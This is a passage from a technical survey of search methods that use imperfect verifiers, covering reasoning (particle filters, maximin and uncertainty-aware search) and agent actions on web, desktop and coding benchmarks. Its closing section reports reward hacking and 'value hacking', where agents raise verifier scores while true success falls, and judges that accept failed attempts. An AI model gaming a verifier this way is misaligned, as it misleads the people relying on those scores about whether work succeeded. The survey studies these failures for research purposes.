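Better results from a less strict selection rule don't prove that the original rule was exploiting verifier errors. Less strict selection behaves more like independent sampling, so wherever beam search does worse than best-of-N, almost any less strict rule should recover some of the lost accuracy. A more demanding test is whether the new rule also beats best-of-N with the same compute. Less strict rules also tend to keep more varied prefixes, and some use more compute, either of which could raise accuracy without reducing verifier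 exploitation.

### Sampling in proportion to the score

Particle filtering replaces beam search's ranking with a weighted lottery. The search runs N prefixes, called particles, side by side and repeats three operations:

1. The generator extends each particle by one step.
2. The verifier scores the new prefixes, and the search turns the scores into weights.
3. The search draws N prefixes at random in proportion to the weights. It can draw the same prefix several times, and it drops any prefix it doesn't draw.

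In the earlier pruning example, prefixes A to D scored 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.40, and only C was viable. A beam of two always discards C. If the search instead makes two draws in proportion to the scores, C survives 47% of the time, and with four draws it survives 72% of the time. But D, which the verifier correctly scores lowest, also survives 47% of the time with four draws. Proportional sampling limits the damage from small errors but loses some of the benefit of accurate scores.

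When the scores are value estimates, each particle's weight should be its new score divided by its old one. Suppose one particle's value falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while another's rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The previous draw already favoured the first particle by three to one, so weighting by the current scores would count that advantage twice. The ratios are 0.67 and 1.67, which favour the particle that has just improved.

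In 2025, Puri and colleagues applied particle filtering to reasoning with language models, and Rohatgi and colleagues cite this as evidence that sampling works better than maximising when verifiers are imperfect. Two later comparisons give weaker support. In one, Song and colleagues tested beam search against REBASE, in which the number of continuations from each prefix grows smoothly with the prefix's score. Across 15 pairs of generators and PRMs on MATH-500, with 4 to 256 candidates, REBASE did better with every pair, but only by 1.1 percentage points on average (65.7% against 64.6%).

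Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a particle method, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic. With 25 particles, the method averaged 57.5%. Beam search with the same predictor of future success averaged 58.7% and generated less text, so sampling candidates by score instead of keeping the highest-scoring ones was not enough to improve results.

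One possible reason is that a particle filter also loses variety. If 25 particles have equal weights and the search makes 25 independent draws, about 36% of the particles are never drawn and are dropped. After many steps, most of the survivors may descend from a few early prefixes, even if the verifier didn't score those prefixes higher than the others.

### Going back at random

A particle filter can't recover a prefix once it has dropped every copy. Rohatgi and colleagues designed VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking) to reverse such losses. VGB follows a single prefix and at each move either adds a step or deletes the latest one. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the resulting prefix. The weight for deleting the latest step is the verifier's score for the current prefix.

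If the scores are exact values, the weights of the possible next steps add up to the current prefix's score, so VGB goes back half the time. If the current prefix scores 0.8 but its possible continuations average 0.2, VGB goes back 80% of the time. An inflated score therefore makes VGB more likely to enter a prefix and more likely to go back from it, and over a long run the two effects cancel.

Backtracking also lets a sampler use scores that arrive late. In the earlier example with ones and zeros, each score did not reflect the latest step, so a sampler that only moved forward gained nothing from the verifier. The effect of a bad step shows up in the next step's score, so VGB can still go back. With that example's values, it goes back 65% of the time after a zero and 41% after a one.

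VGB makes the search much longer. With exact values, it is as likely to retreat as to advance, and it takes an average of H² moves to first complete an output of H steps. For 20 steps, that is 400 moves instead of 20. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB's errors don't grow with output length if the verifier's estimates are always within a fixed factor of the true values and the final score is exact.

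Rohatgi and colleagues mostly measured how closely the outputs match the target distribution. In one experiment, a small language model trained to write balanced strings of mostly square brackets had to complete an opening made only of round ones. They compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n and with blockwise sampling in proportion to the scores. They tried many block lengths and up to 32 candidates per block. With 32 candidates, all three methods made about the same number of calls to the generator. No setting of the other two methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct strings.

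In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of test-case lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, but the number of distinct test cases was hardly higher. A third task, which used a simple rule instead of a trained verifier, was to write an English sentence without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from step-by-step sampling.

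Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these benefits require extra computation. The bracket experiment is the clearest evidence that backtracking itself helps, because the methods it compared made roughly the same number of calls to the generator. None of the three tasks requires a long chain of reasoning towards a single right answer, so the results don't show whether VGB would beat best-of-N on mathematics.

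### Keeping a varied set of prefixes

Joo and Klabjan tested their rule, maximin search, on the usual mathematics benchmarks. It works like beam search but judges the kept prefixes as a group. Because a verifier tends to overrate similar prefixes together, a group of near-copies is riskier than its scores suggest. The search chooses the group of a fixed size with the highest value of

J = Σ sᵢ − B √( Σ Σ Kᵢⱼ ).

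Here sᵢ is the score of a kept prefix. Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of two kept prefixes, from 0 for unrelated prefixes to 1 for identical ones, and the double sum includes each prefix paired with itself. The search calculates similarity from the PRM's internal representation of each prefix. B sets the size of the penalty, and B = 0 gives ordinary beam search. Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty equals the largest total error the group could have if similar prefixes have similar errors.

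The rule can keep prefix C in the pruning example. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9, C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, and the penalty is 0.3. Keeping A and B gives 1.59 − 0.3√3.8, or 1.01. Keeping A and C gives 1.55 − 0.3√2.4, or 1.09, so the search keeps C, the viable prefix, despite its lower score.

Joo and Klabjan calculated the penalty from how much the step scores vary within a solution, without further training. The generators were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and the verifier was a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. Both searches kept a quarter of the 16 or 64 candidates at each step. The table shows accuracy in percent.

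| Generator | Problems | Best-of-16 | PRM beam search, 16 | Maximin, 16 | Best-of-64 | PRM beam search, 64 | Maximin, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen | MATH-500 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen | AIME 2025 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
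| Phi | GSM8K | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi | MATH-500 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Phi | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Phi | AIME 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

On MATH-500 with Qwen and 16 candidates, maximin search scored 4.4 points higher than beam search, which trailed best-of-N by 2.8 points. Maximin search therefore beat best-of-N by 1.6 points. It also beat best-of-N in all eight comparisons across GSM8K and MATH-500, by an average of 1.6 points. Any single difference of this size could be due to chance, since the standard error of a 75% accuracy on 500 problems is 1.9 points, but winning all eight comparisons is good evidence of a small real gain. Choosing the group added only about 0.3% to the running time.

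The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 17% to 35% over PRM beam search, is a relative gain, and very low AIME scores inflate it. On AIME 2024, going from 8.9% to 16.7% is a relative gain of 88%, but only about two more problems solved out of 30. The AIME figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its table.

#### A test with added noise

Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems from MATH-500. With a standard deviation of 1.0, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3.0, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%.

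The accuracies without noise are unclear. The paper gives 76% for beam search in one place and 71% in another, and 79% for maximin search. If each method solved a whole number of the 100 problems, the percentage losses fit starting accuracies of 71% for beam search and 74% for maximin search. The larger noise would then have lowered these to 59% and 70%. In that case, maximin search still lost much less accuracy, but its lead without noise was within the margin of error.

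Noise with a standard deviation of 3.0 overwhelms scores that normally lie between 0 and 1, leaving very little information in them. Maximin search therefore can't have improved results by making better use of the scores. The noise also makes step scores vary more within each solution, which raises the penalty B, so the search was probably selecting mainly for variety.

Joo and Klabjan's temperature experiment gives similar evidence. Maximin search beat likelihood-based beam search by the most, 8.0 points, when a low sampling temperature made the candidates most alike, and by only 4.0 points at the highest temperature. *ETS* (2025) introduces a search that removes redundant prefixes to save memory, but it also treats variety as affecting accuracy in its own right, because variety promotes exploration. Maximin search may therefore help even if the verifier's errors lack the structure that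 its penalty assumes. An experiment could test this by applying the same penalty to a verifier whose mistakes are known and counting how often overrated prefixes survive.

### Using the verifier's uncertainty

Another approach is to distrust only the scores that seem unreliable. In their follow-up experiment on GSM8K, Yu, Li and Wang used a value model that also predicts how uncertain each estimate is. Their search chooses prefixes with a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each candidate and keeps those with the highest draws. The draws vary more when the predicted uncertainty is higher, so a candidate with an uncertain score is kept only some of the time.

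In the earlier example, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B scored a wrong step 0.09 above a correct one. Beam search that keeps only one prefix would always choose the wrong step, while Thompson sampling would choose the correct one about 31% of the time.

With 16 finished solutions, the new rule raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.5%. Independent sampling reached 90.8% with the same number of solutions and much less text. The rule repaired nearly all the damage from selection at that size, but search had no advantage over independent sampling, so the result supports the diagnosis more than the method.

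#### Scoring uncertain prefixes again

Two different methods from 2026 are both called Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search, and they had opposite results. The version by Song and colleagues measures uncertainty by the spread of repeated scores, as in their test of unfamiliar solutions. At each step, the search does the following:

1. It scores every candidate seven times and calculates the average and the spread.
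2. It labels candidates with a large spread as unfamiliar.
3. It scores an unfamiliar candidate more times if an optimistic estimate of its value comes within 0.04 of the best familiar candidate's average.
4. It gives each candidate a number of continuations in proportion to the exponential of its average score divided by 0.2.

The optimistic estimate adds a bonus that grows with the number of steps. At the fifth step, the bonus is about 0.20 after seven scores, so an unfamiliar candidate gets more scores if its average is no more than 0.24 below the best. The rule in the last step also gives higher-scoring candidates only a moderate advantage. Before rounding, a candidate that scores 0.85 gets 57% more continuations than one that scores 0.76.

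Repeated scoring uses computation that the search could have used to generate more candidates. Song and colleagues measured 571 milliseconds to generate a step and 32 to score one, so they counted 18 scores as one generated step and gave every method the same total budget. They also ran the search with a single score per candidate and no measure of uncertainty. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

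| Generator and PRM | Best-of-N | Beam search | Their search without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 84.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 82.7% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 61.0% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 64.5% |

Spreading continuations more evenly gained 1.5 to 2.5 points over beam search, but with Math-Shepherd's PRM the search still did worse than best-of-N. Adding uncertainty to the selection rule gained another 2.1 to 6.8 points and put the search ahead of best-of-N for all three pairs of solution generator and PRM. Extra computation doesn't explain this gain if the computation was counted correctly. The largest gain came with Llama's solutions and Math-Shepherd's PRM, the pair for which scores were least useful to beam search.

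Part of the improvement may come from averaging several scores, which makes any noisy score more accurate. An experiment could separate this from the benefit of knowing which scores to doubt by scoring every candidate the same number of times and ignoring the spread of its scores. Song and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for uncertainty-aware selection assumes that the verifier doesn't consistently overrate any step.

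Song and colleagues also tested DORA, which divides the budget among distinct lines of reasoning and doesn't measure uncertainty. Over all 15 pairs, DORA averaged 68.8% on MATH-500, compared with 64.6% for beam search and 70.6% for the uncertainty-aware search. Here too, a rule based on variety is a strong alternative, since it achieved about 70% of the uncertainty-aware search's gain over beam search. A version of the uncertainty-aware search with a small trained controller that adjusts the thresholds and budgets at each step averaged 72.4%.

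#### Sampling more where the verifier is uncertain

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports a negative result for the other method of that name. The method trains a separate model to predict when the PRM is unreliable, then samples more continuations from prefixes where predicted uncertainty is high. The uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data, but with instruction-tuned generators the search only matched beam search. With generators trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method consistently lowered accuracy as the computing budget grew.

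The paper's explanation is that search leads to unfamiliar prefixes, where the uncertainty model fails for the same reason as the PRM. The way the method uses uncertainty may also matter, because sampling more candidates from an uncertain prefix gives the search more large scoring errors to choose from, and the search still ranks the candidates by PRM score. Song and colleagues' version rescores the same candidates, which reduces the scoring errors. The two papers use different generators and estimate uncertainty differently, so this second explanation remains untested.

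### Combining guided search with a vote

The experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues come closest to separating the possible causes, because they vary the scores, the search rule and the final choice. Their method, also called Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, builds five solutions that never compete with one another. It uses two verifiers based on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. One estimates the probability V that the latest step is correct, and the other estimates the probability Q that the prefix will lead to a right answer. Each solution grows as follows:

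1. The generator proposes one next step.
2. The search accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α, where α sets how strongly the search trusts the scores.
3. If the search rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to five in all.
4. If the search rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, with higher-scoring steps more likely.

The answer is a majority vote among the five solutions. The search often accepts a step before the fifth proposal, so it can generate less text than beam search. With α = 5, it used 30% fewer tokens than beam search guided by V and scored 81.2% on MATH, compared with 77.4% for beam search.

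The next table shows accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks. Beam search also kept five prefixes and sampled five continuations of each. "Top score" means it returned the finished solution with the highest score, and "vote" means it took a majority vote among the finished solutions.

| Scores used | Beam search, top score | Beam search, vote | New method, α = 5 | New method, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
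| V, step correctness | 46.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Q, future success | 58.7% | 60.7% | 57.5% | 62.4% |
| Both | 53.6% | 60.8% | 61.9% | 63.1% |

With both scores, voting improved beam search by 7.2 points, and the new method with α = 10 added another 2.3. With V alone, the gains were 11.0 and 4.8 points. Much of the harm in these beam searches therefore came from the final choice rather than from pruning.

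The harm was greatest outside mathematics, where the verifiers had no training. On ScienceQA, beam search guided by V scored 44.8% when it returned its top-scoring solution, compared with 56.0% for a single unguided answer. When it used a vote instead, it scored 62.1%. The final solutions evidently still contained many right answers, but the verifier often scored wrong ones higher. In tests on 100 problems from each benchmark, widening beam search with V began to reduce accuracy on ScienceQA once the search kept three or more prefixes and sampled as many continuations of each. On MATH, which resembles the verifiers' training data, beam search remained competitive.

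#### Variety, computation and trust

Fadeeva and colleagues' results also suggest that variety and computation explain only part of the improvement. Ordinary sampling of 25 solutions, with votes weighted by V, averaged 59.4%. Deliberately sampling 25 different solutions and voting the same way averaged 60.6%. Both methods generated almost as much text as the new method with α = 10, which averaged 63.1%. Variety without guidance therefore added 1.2 points, and guidance during generation added another 2.5.

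Extra computation explains some of the new method's lead over beam search. With α = 10, the method used about a third more computation than beam search guided by Q with a vote, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher. With α = 1, it used slightly less computation than that beam search, and its accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

Average accuracy rose from 59.5% with α = 1 to 63.1% with α = 10, then fell slightly to 62.5% with α = 20. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that search should simply trust its scores less, because a higher α makes the search favor high-scoring steps more strongly. Suppose V × Q is 0.63 for one step and 0.54 for another. When the generator proposes them, the search is 1.2 times as likely to accept the first as the second with α = 1, and 4.7 times as likely with α = 10. As α grows without limit, each solution becomes an ordinary run of step-level best-of-5.

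The best setting therefore relies quite heavily on the verifiers' scores at each step. It probably limits the harm from verifier errors by keeping the five solutions separate, so that one overrated prefix can't end up in all of them, and by using a vote that ignores the final scores. Five independent runs of step-level best-of-5, followed by a majority vote, would test this, because they would keep the separation and the vote but remove the randomness from selection.

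## Search over the actions of agents

A search over reasoning can discard a paragraph and just return to the earlier prefix, because the prefix is only text. An agent's action changes something outside the model, such as a file, a web form or a shopping order. To compare two actions by trying both, a search has to restore the environment before trying the second. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, adds that the same action can have different effects on different occasions, so a search can't list future states in advance as it can in mathematics.

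### Undoing an action

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) calls an environment non-serializable if a program can't save its state at any given moment and restore it later. Its main example is the Docker container, a common isolated workspace for software agents. The standard tool for saving a running container doesn't reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. A search could instead repeat all the earlier actions in a fresh container, but this may mean compiling code and running tests again, and process timing or the system clock can change the result. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes similar problems for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

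Two systems remove part of the obstacle. *SPROUT* (2026) runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine and saves the whole file system after every turn. It forbids background processes, so everything that persists between turns is on disk, and a fresh machine can start from any saved copy. *SPROUT* uses the saved states for training. *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves the memory of running processes and can return to an earlier state within milliseconds, which makes it suitable for tree search.

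Restoring a sandbox doesn't recall an email or cancel an order placed with a real shop. A search can simulate the outcomes of such actions instead of taking them. In WebDreamer, introduced by *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), a language model predicts what would follow each candidate action, a scoring function rates the predictions, and the agent takes the highest-rated action.

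The verifier then judges the simulation's prediction of an action's effect, which adds a source of error. Suppose a button cancels all of a customer's orders, but the simulation predicts that it will cancel only the one the customer no longer wants. A verifier could judge the predicted page correctly and still choose the button, which would cancel every order. Selection will also favour actions whose outcomes the simulation predicts too optimistically. *WebSynthesis* (2025) notes that how well such methods work depends heavily on how realistic the simulation is.

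Simulation also doesn't help if every candidate action is bad, because the agent still has to take one of them. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) therefore uses the simulated outcomes as feedback to refine the candidates before the agent acts.

In a simpler design, the verifier scores the candidate actions directly, given the task and the history. It still has to predict what each action will do, but no separate model generates that prediction as text.

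### Tree search with restored states

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tested tree search on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on working copies of real websites. The agent and the verifier both used GPT-4o. At each point in a task, the search repeats three operations:

1. It takes the most promising unexamined state. To return to that state, it resets the website and repeats the actions that led there.
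2. The verifier looks at screenshots and answers whether the task is complete (1), on the way to success (0.5) or failing (0). The state's score is the average of 20 such answers.
3. If the score is high enough, or the search has examined 20 states, the agent goes to the best state found so far. Otherwise, the search tries up to 5 further actions and adds the resulting states to its list.

This search scores the actual effects of each action, not simulated ones. It raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a related set of 812 tasks. The agent could take only 5 actions per task, although the hardest tasks take a person 10 or more. Without search, the same agent solved only 19.8% of the VisualWebArena tasks even with a limit of 30 actions.

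Koh and colleagues varied the size of the search on 200 of the tasks. Success rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a budget of 5 states and 37.0% with a budget of 20. With 5 actions per state and a budget of 20, success was 32.0% at a depth of 1, 35.0% at 2, 35.5% at 3 and 37.0% at 5. More search never reduced success, but these searches are small compared with those on mathematics problems. Even a budget of 20 means up to 20 times as many calls to the language model.

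Verifier quality mattered about as much as search size. When the verifier gave a single answer per state instead of an average of 20, success fell from 37.0% to 28.5%. Replacing the verifier with the benchmark's own success test raised success from 37.0% to 43.5%. The verifier's errors therefore lowered success by at least 6.5 percentage points, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of overrating failures from that of missing successes.

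Later agents have done better. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) lists success rates on VisualWebArena of 29% for this search agent and 34% for a later one that uses MCTS. The paper's own agent reached 45% without search, while the two search agents used 4.9 and 9.3 times as many tokens. The agents differ in more than search, so these figures don't show that search no longer helps.

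### Choosing each action before taking it

Zainullina and colleagues avoid restoring states by choosing among 4 candidate actions before the agent takes one. They call this 1-step lookahead, but it is step-level best-of-n because no candidate is executed or simulated before the choice. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes reported problems in real software projects. The agent was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B. The verifier was a Llama 3.1 70B model trained to predict an attempt's final outcome, using 80,000 successful and failed attempts.

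On 50 of the tasks, using the verifier to choose each action from several candidates raised the success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate rose from 22.0% to 29.2%, although the verifier was not trained on GPT-4o's attempts. Performance stopped improving at 8 candidates, which Zainullina and colleagues attribute to the limits of the verifier.

What the verifier learns to predict also affects how the agent behaves. A discount factor makes a later success count for less than an earlier one. With a stronger discount, attempts became shorter and success fell. Zainullina and colleagues read the attempts and found that a longer horizon made the agent less likely to skip useful steps, such as running tests or reproducing the reported problem.

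Choudhury used the same design in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. At each turn, a verifier with 3 billion parameters chose among 16 candidates from an agent of the same size. On 134 unfamiliar games, selection raised the initial agent's success rate from 64.9% to 67.9%. It raised the rate from 73.9% to 84.3% after one round of training, and from 88.1% to 91.0% after two more rounds.

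#### Weak and strong verifiers

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed the verifier. The agent, TMAX-9B, worked through TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and succeeded 50.0% of the time on its own. The first three verifiers in the table use the agent's own model in different ways.

| Verifier | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
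| Same model, all candidates at once | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Same model, in pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Same model, in pairs, after training | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all candidates at once | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Doubling the number of candidates added at most 1.7 points with the weaker verifiers and 3.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 9B agent had evidently proposed many useful actions that its own model failed to identify. A developer with access to GPT-5.6 Sol might prefer to use it for the whole task, so the last row is more useful for diagnosing the agent's weaknesses than as a method to adopt.

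The training used 117,000 comparisons written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Afterwards, about two thirds of the verifier's clear mistakes, as classified by another OpenAI model, were about what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. A search might avoid these mistakes if it could try the command and then restore the state, instead of predicting the effect.

The trained verifier chose the same action as GPT-5.6 Sol 68% of the time in the first four turns, but 54% of the time in turns 17 to 32. In their analysis of reasoning, Joo and Klabjan assumed that verifier errors never grow from one step to the next. The drop in agreement suggests that this assumption may fail for agents, whose environments become more complicated as they work, though agreement with a stronger model isn't the same as accuracy.

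Large agents benefit too. When the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron3 Ultra chose among its own actions, its success rate on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 50.9% to 56.2%. Robots and other embodied agents may need a specially trained verifier, since *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) found that fine-tuning was crucial for extra candidates to help.

### Choosing among complete attempts

An agent can also attempt the whole task several times in separate copies of the environment, and a judge then picks one attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, tested this on 361 tasks from OSWorld, which cover ordinary work on an Ubuntu desktop. Each attempt could take up to 100 steps.

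Behavior Judge first summarises what each action changed, using screenshots from before and after it, because a full record of screenshots is long and mostly irrelevant. A language model then compares the summaries of all attempts. With 10 attempts, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 60.2% for GPT-5 Mini and from 62.6% to 69.9% for GPT-5. Ten attempts split between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%, slightly above the human rate of 72.4%.

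Most of the cost comes from generating the attempts. One attempt by GPT-5 cost $0.72 and took about 15 minutes on average, so 10 attempts cost about $7.20, while the final comparison cost $0.03. The attempts can run in parallel if enough copies of the environment are available.

How the judge compares attempts also matters. When a judge scored each of GPT-5 Mini's attempts separately, its choices succeeded slightly more often than the average attempt at around 4 attempts, but its success rate then levelled off and dropped to 50.4% at around 10. Behavior Judge, choosing from the same attempts, kept improving as their number grew. Drawing attempts from more models didn't always help. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues drew 4 attempts from four different models, coverage was 80.5%, but the judge's choice succeeded only 68.4% of the time. With two attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus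 4.5, coverage was lower, at 79.1%, but the success rate was higher, at 71.6%.

Small trained verifiers can improve on the results of strong agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to choose among complete attempts. The attempts it chose succeeded on 90.2% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 78.0% in SWE-bench Verified. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among the same attempts, the success rates were 84.3% and 75.8%. Single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8% and 75.6% of the time.

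#### Judges that accept failed attempts

A judge evaluates the whole attempt, including its actual effects, but can still be too lenient. Andrade and colleagues used language models that can process images to judge about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. GPT-4.1 Mini marked only 40% of the failed attempts as failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55% and GPT-5 78%. The models' reasoning often justified flawed behaviour, such as buying the first search result when the task was to buy the cheapest product.

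On VisualWebArena, where 47% of the attempts succeeded, one such judge accepted 90% of the successes and rejected 47% of the failures, so only 60% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. Taking a majority vote among several judgments hardly changed these rates, as we would expect if the errors were systematic. It helped more to have the model describe what a good attempt would look like before it saw the actual one. With this method, 72% of the attempts it accepted from the same set had succeeded.

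Judges' scores may also barely separate good attempts from similar bad ones. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined scores from GPT-5.6 Luna on 36 command-line tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. The median gap in score between the two was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 for 14 of the tasks.

#### Side effects of repeated attempts

An agent that makes 10 attempts at a task causes the side effects of all 10, whichever attempt the judge prefers. If each attempt orders a product from a real shop, the user receives 10 products. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that attempts can interfere with one another through shared email accounts, cloud storage or shopping carts, even when each runs in its own virtual machine. Choosing each action before executing it requires only one environment, and only the chosen actions are carried out.

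### Action-level and whole-attempt selection on the same tasks

Four experiments tested both kinds of selection with the same agents. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reading files, the largest gain came from choosing among attempts. Tree search did better on web tasks, and the results on software and command-line tasks depended on the number of attempts and the model. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the GAIA experiment, which used GPT-4.1. The numbers in brackets are the candidates per action or the number of attempts.

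| Experiment | One attempt | Choosing actions | Choosing among attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, GPT-4o | 24.5% | 37.0% (tree search) | 30% (7) | – |
| Zainullina and colleagues, Qwen 72B | 22.8% | 32.4% (4) | 37.6% (10) | 44.1% |
| Zainullina and colleagues, GPT-4o | 22.0% | 29.2% (4) | 34.0% (5) | 40.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 55.8% | 58.8% (4) | 63.0% (4) | – |
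| Kang and colleagues, TMAX-4B | 38.8% | 43.9% (8) | 34.7% (3) | 46.9% |
| Kang and colleagues, TMAX-9B | 50.0% | 57.1% (8) | 55.1% (3) | 66.3% |
| Kang and colleagues, TMAX-27B | 71.1% | 76.2% (8) | 73.5% (3) | 80.6% |

The budgets within a row are not equal. Tree search with a budget of 20 used roughly four times as much computation as 5 complete attempts. With a budget of 5, it used about the same amount and succeeded 32.0% of the time, only 2 points above where choosing among complete attempts stopped improving. For Qwen 72B, 5 attempts gave 32.3%, almost the same as choosing among 4 candidates for each action. Zainullina and colleagues point out that most of an agent's computation goes to rereading its long history, while extra candidates multiply only the text it writes. Extra attempts multiply both the rereading and the writing.

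With TMAX-9B, Kang and colleagues found that choosing actions with the trained verifier matched the success rate of choosing among 5 complete attempts, and they estimated that it used about a third as many tokens. Part of this advantage comes from the training, since an untrained model judged the complete attempts. When the verifier for actions was also untrained, the two methods had nearly equal success rates of 54.8% and 55.1%. The verifier wrote about 126,000 tokens per attempt when it compared actions in pairs, compared with 600 when it chose from the whole list at once.

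Choosing actions and choosing among attempts worked best together in every experiment that combined them. Choosing actions makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and choosing among attempts can still reject one that went wrong early. With the Qwen agent, however, the advantage of choosing actions shrank as the number of attempts grew.

On GAIA, a single attempt solved 92 of the 165 questions. Choosing among 4 attempts solved 104 and choosing each action solved 97, but the difference between these two could be due to chance. Beam search solved 94, and a form of tree search with separate subtrees solved 92. These results used a judge that compared the candidates together. When the judge scored each candidate separately, beam search solved 89 and tree search solved 84, both fewer than a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the searches' dependence on accurate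 verifier signals. On the hardest level, choosing each action did best, but it solved only 10 of 26 questions, compared with 8 for choosing among attempts.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give another reason to select among complete attempts. An agent that selects among single actions stays with its current plan, so it may follow a difficult route well and never try an easier one. They compare their results with those of GTA1, which selects each action and reached 63.4% on OSWorld with GPT-5. But GTA1 is a different agent, so its result is weak evidence about which kind of selection is better.

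Choosing actions never reduced success in the table, while choosing among attempts reduced it for TMAX-4B by about four tasks. From the earlier bound, we would expect choosing actions to be riskier. An agent that takes 30 actions and chooses among 8 candidates each time can move up to 36 nats from its unaided behaviour, compared with at most 0.43 nats when choosing among 3 attempts. Many actions are probably so predictable that the 8 candidates are nearly the same, which would keep the true distance far below the bound.

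### Evidence of verifier exploitation

None of these agent studies plots both the verifier's score and true success against search width or depth. Koh and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues report success for different settings, but not how the scores of the chosen actions changed. Kang and colleagues also had no correct labels for individual actions, so they couldn't measure the verifier's errors directly. A plateau in success could mean that the verifier had begun to choose overrated actions, or that the extra candidates were no better.

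In the OSWorld experiment that scored attempts separately, success fell at around 10 attempts, as we would expect if the judge overrated some failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't report how that judge's scores changed, but they describe one kind of failure that their own judge overrated. In some attempts, a coding program completed the work in one step, and the agent then overwrote it by clicking around in the interface. These attempts had longer and richer summaries than attempts that stopped after the coding step, and their judge preferred them.

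Zainullina and colleagues come closest to measuring exploitation during search. They compared the verifier's average scores over the course of an attempt, with and without selection among actions. Selection raised the scores of failed attempts, an effect they call value hacking. Some increase is unavoidable when a search always takes the highest of 4 scores, and some failed attempts may have come closer to success. They made this comparison only at this width, where selection still increased success overall. They suggest retraining the verifier repeatedly on the misleading attempts that the search finds.

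*AgentPRM* (2025) reports that its verifier improved results more steadily than other verifiers did as search increased, and mentions false positives and reward hacking as possible reasons for the others' weaker results. Choudhury attributes part of the shrinking benefit from extra candidates in ALFWorld to over-optimization, but the later agents also had less room to improve.

Choudhury trained an agent to maximise the score of a verifier that had learned from 10,000 attempts, and recorded both the score and the agent's success rate. The score kept rising, but after 400 training steps the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%. Comparing several verifiers trained on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. The result shows that an agent can exploit such a verifier, but not how many candidates a search would need to do the same,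 because training changes the agent's weights and can move its behaviour much further than a search does.

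## Developers' reports and search with an exact checker

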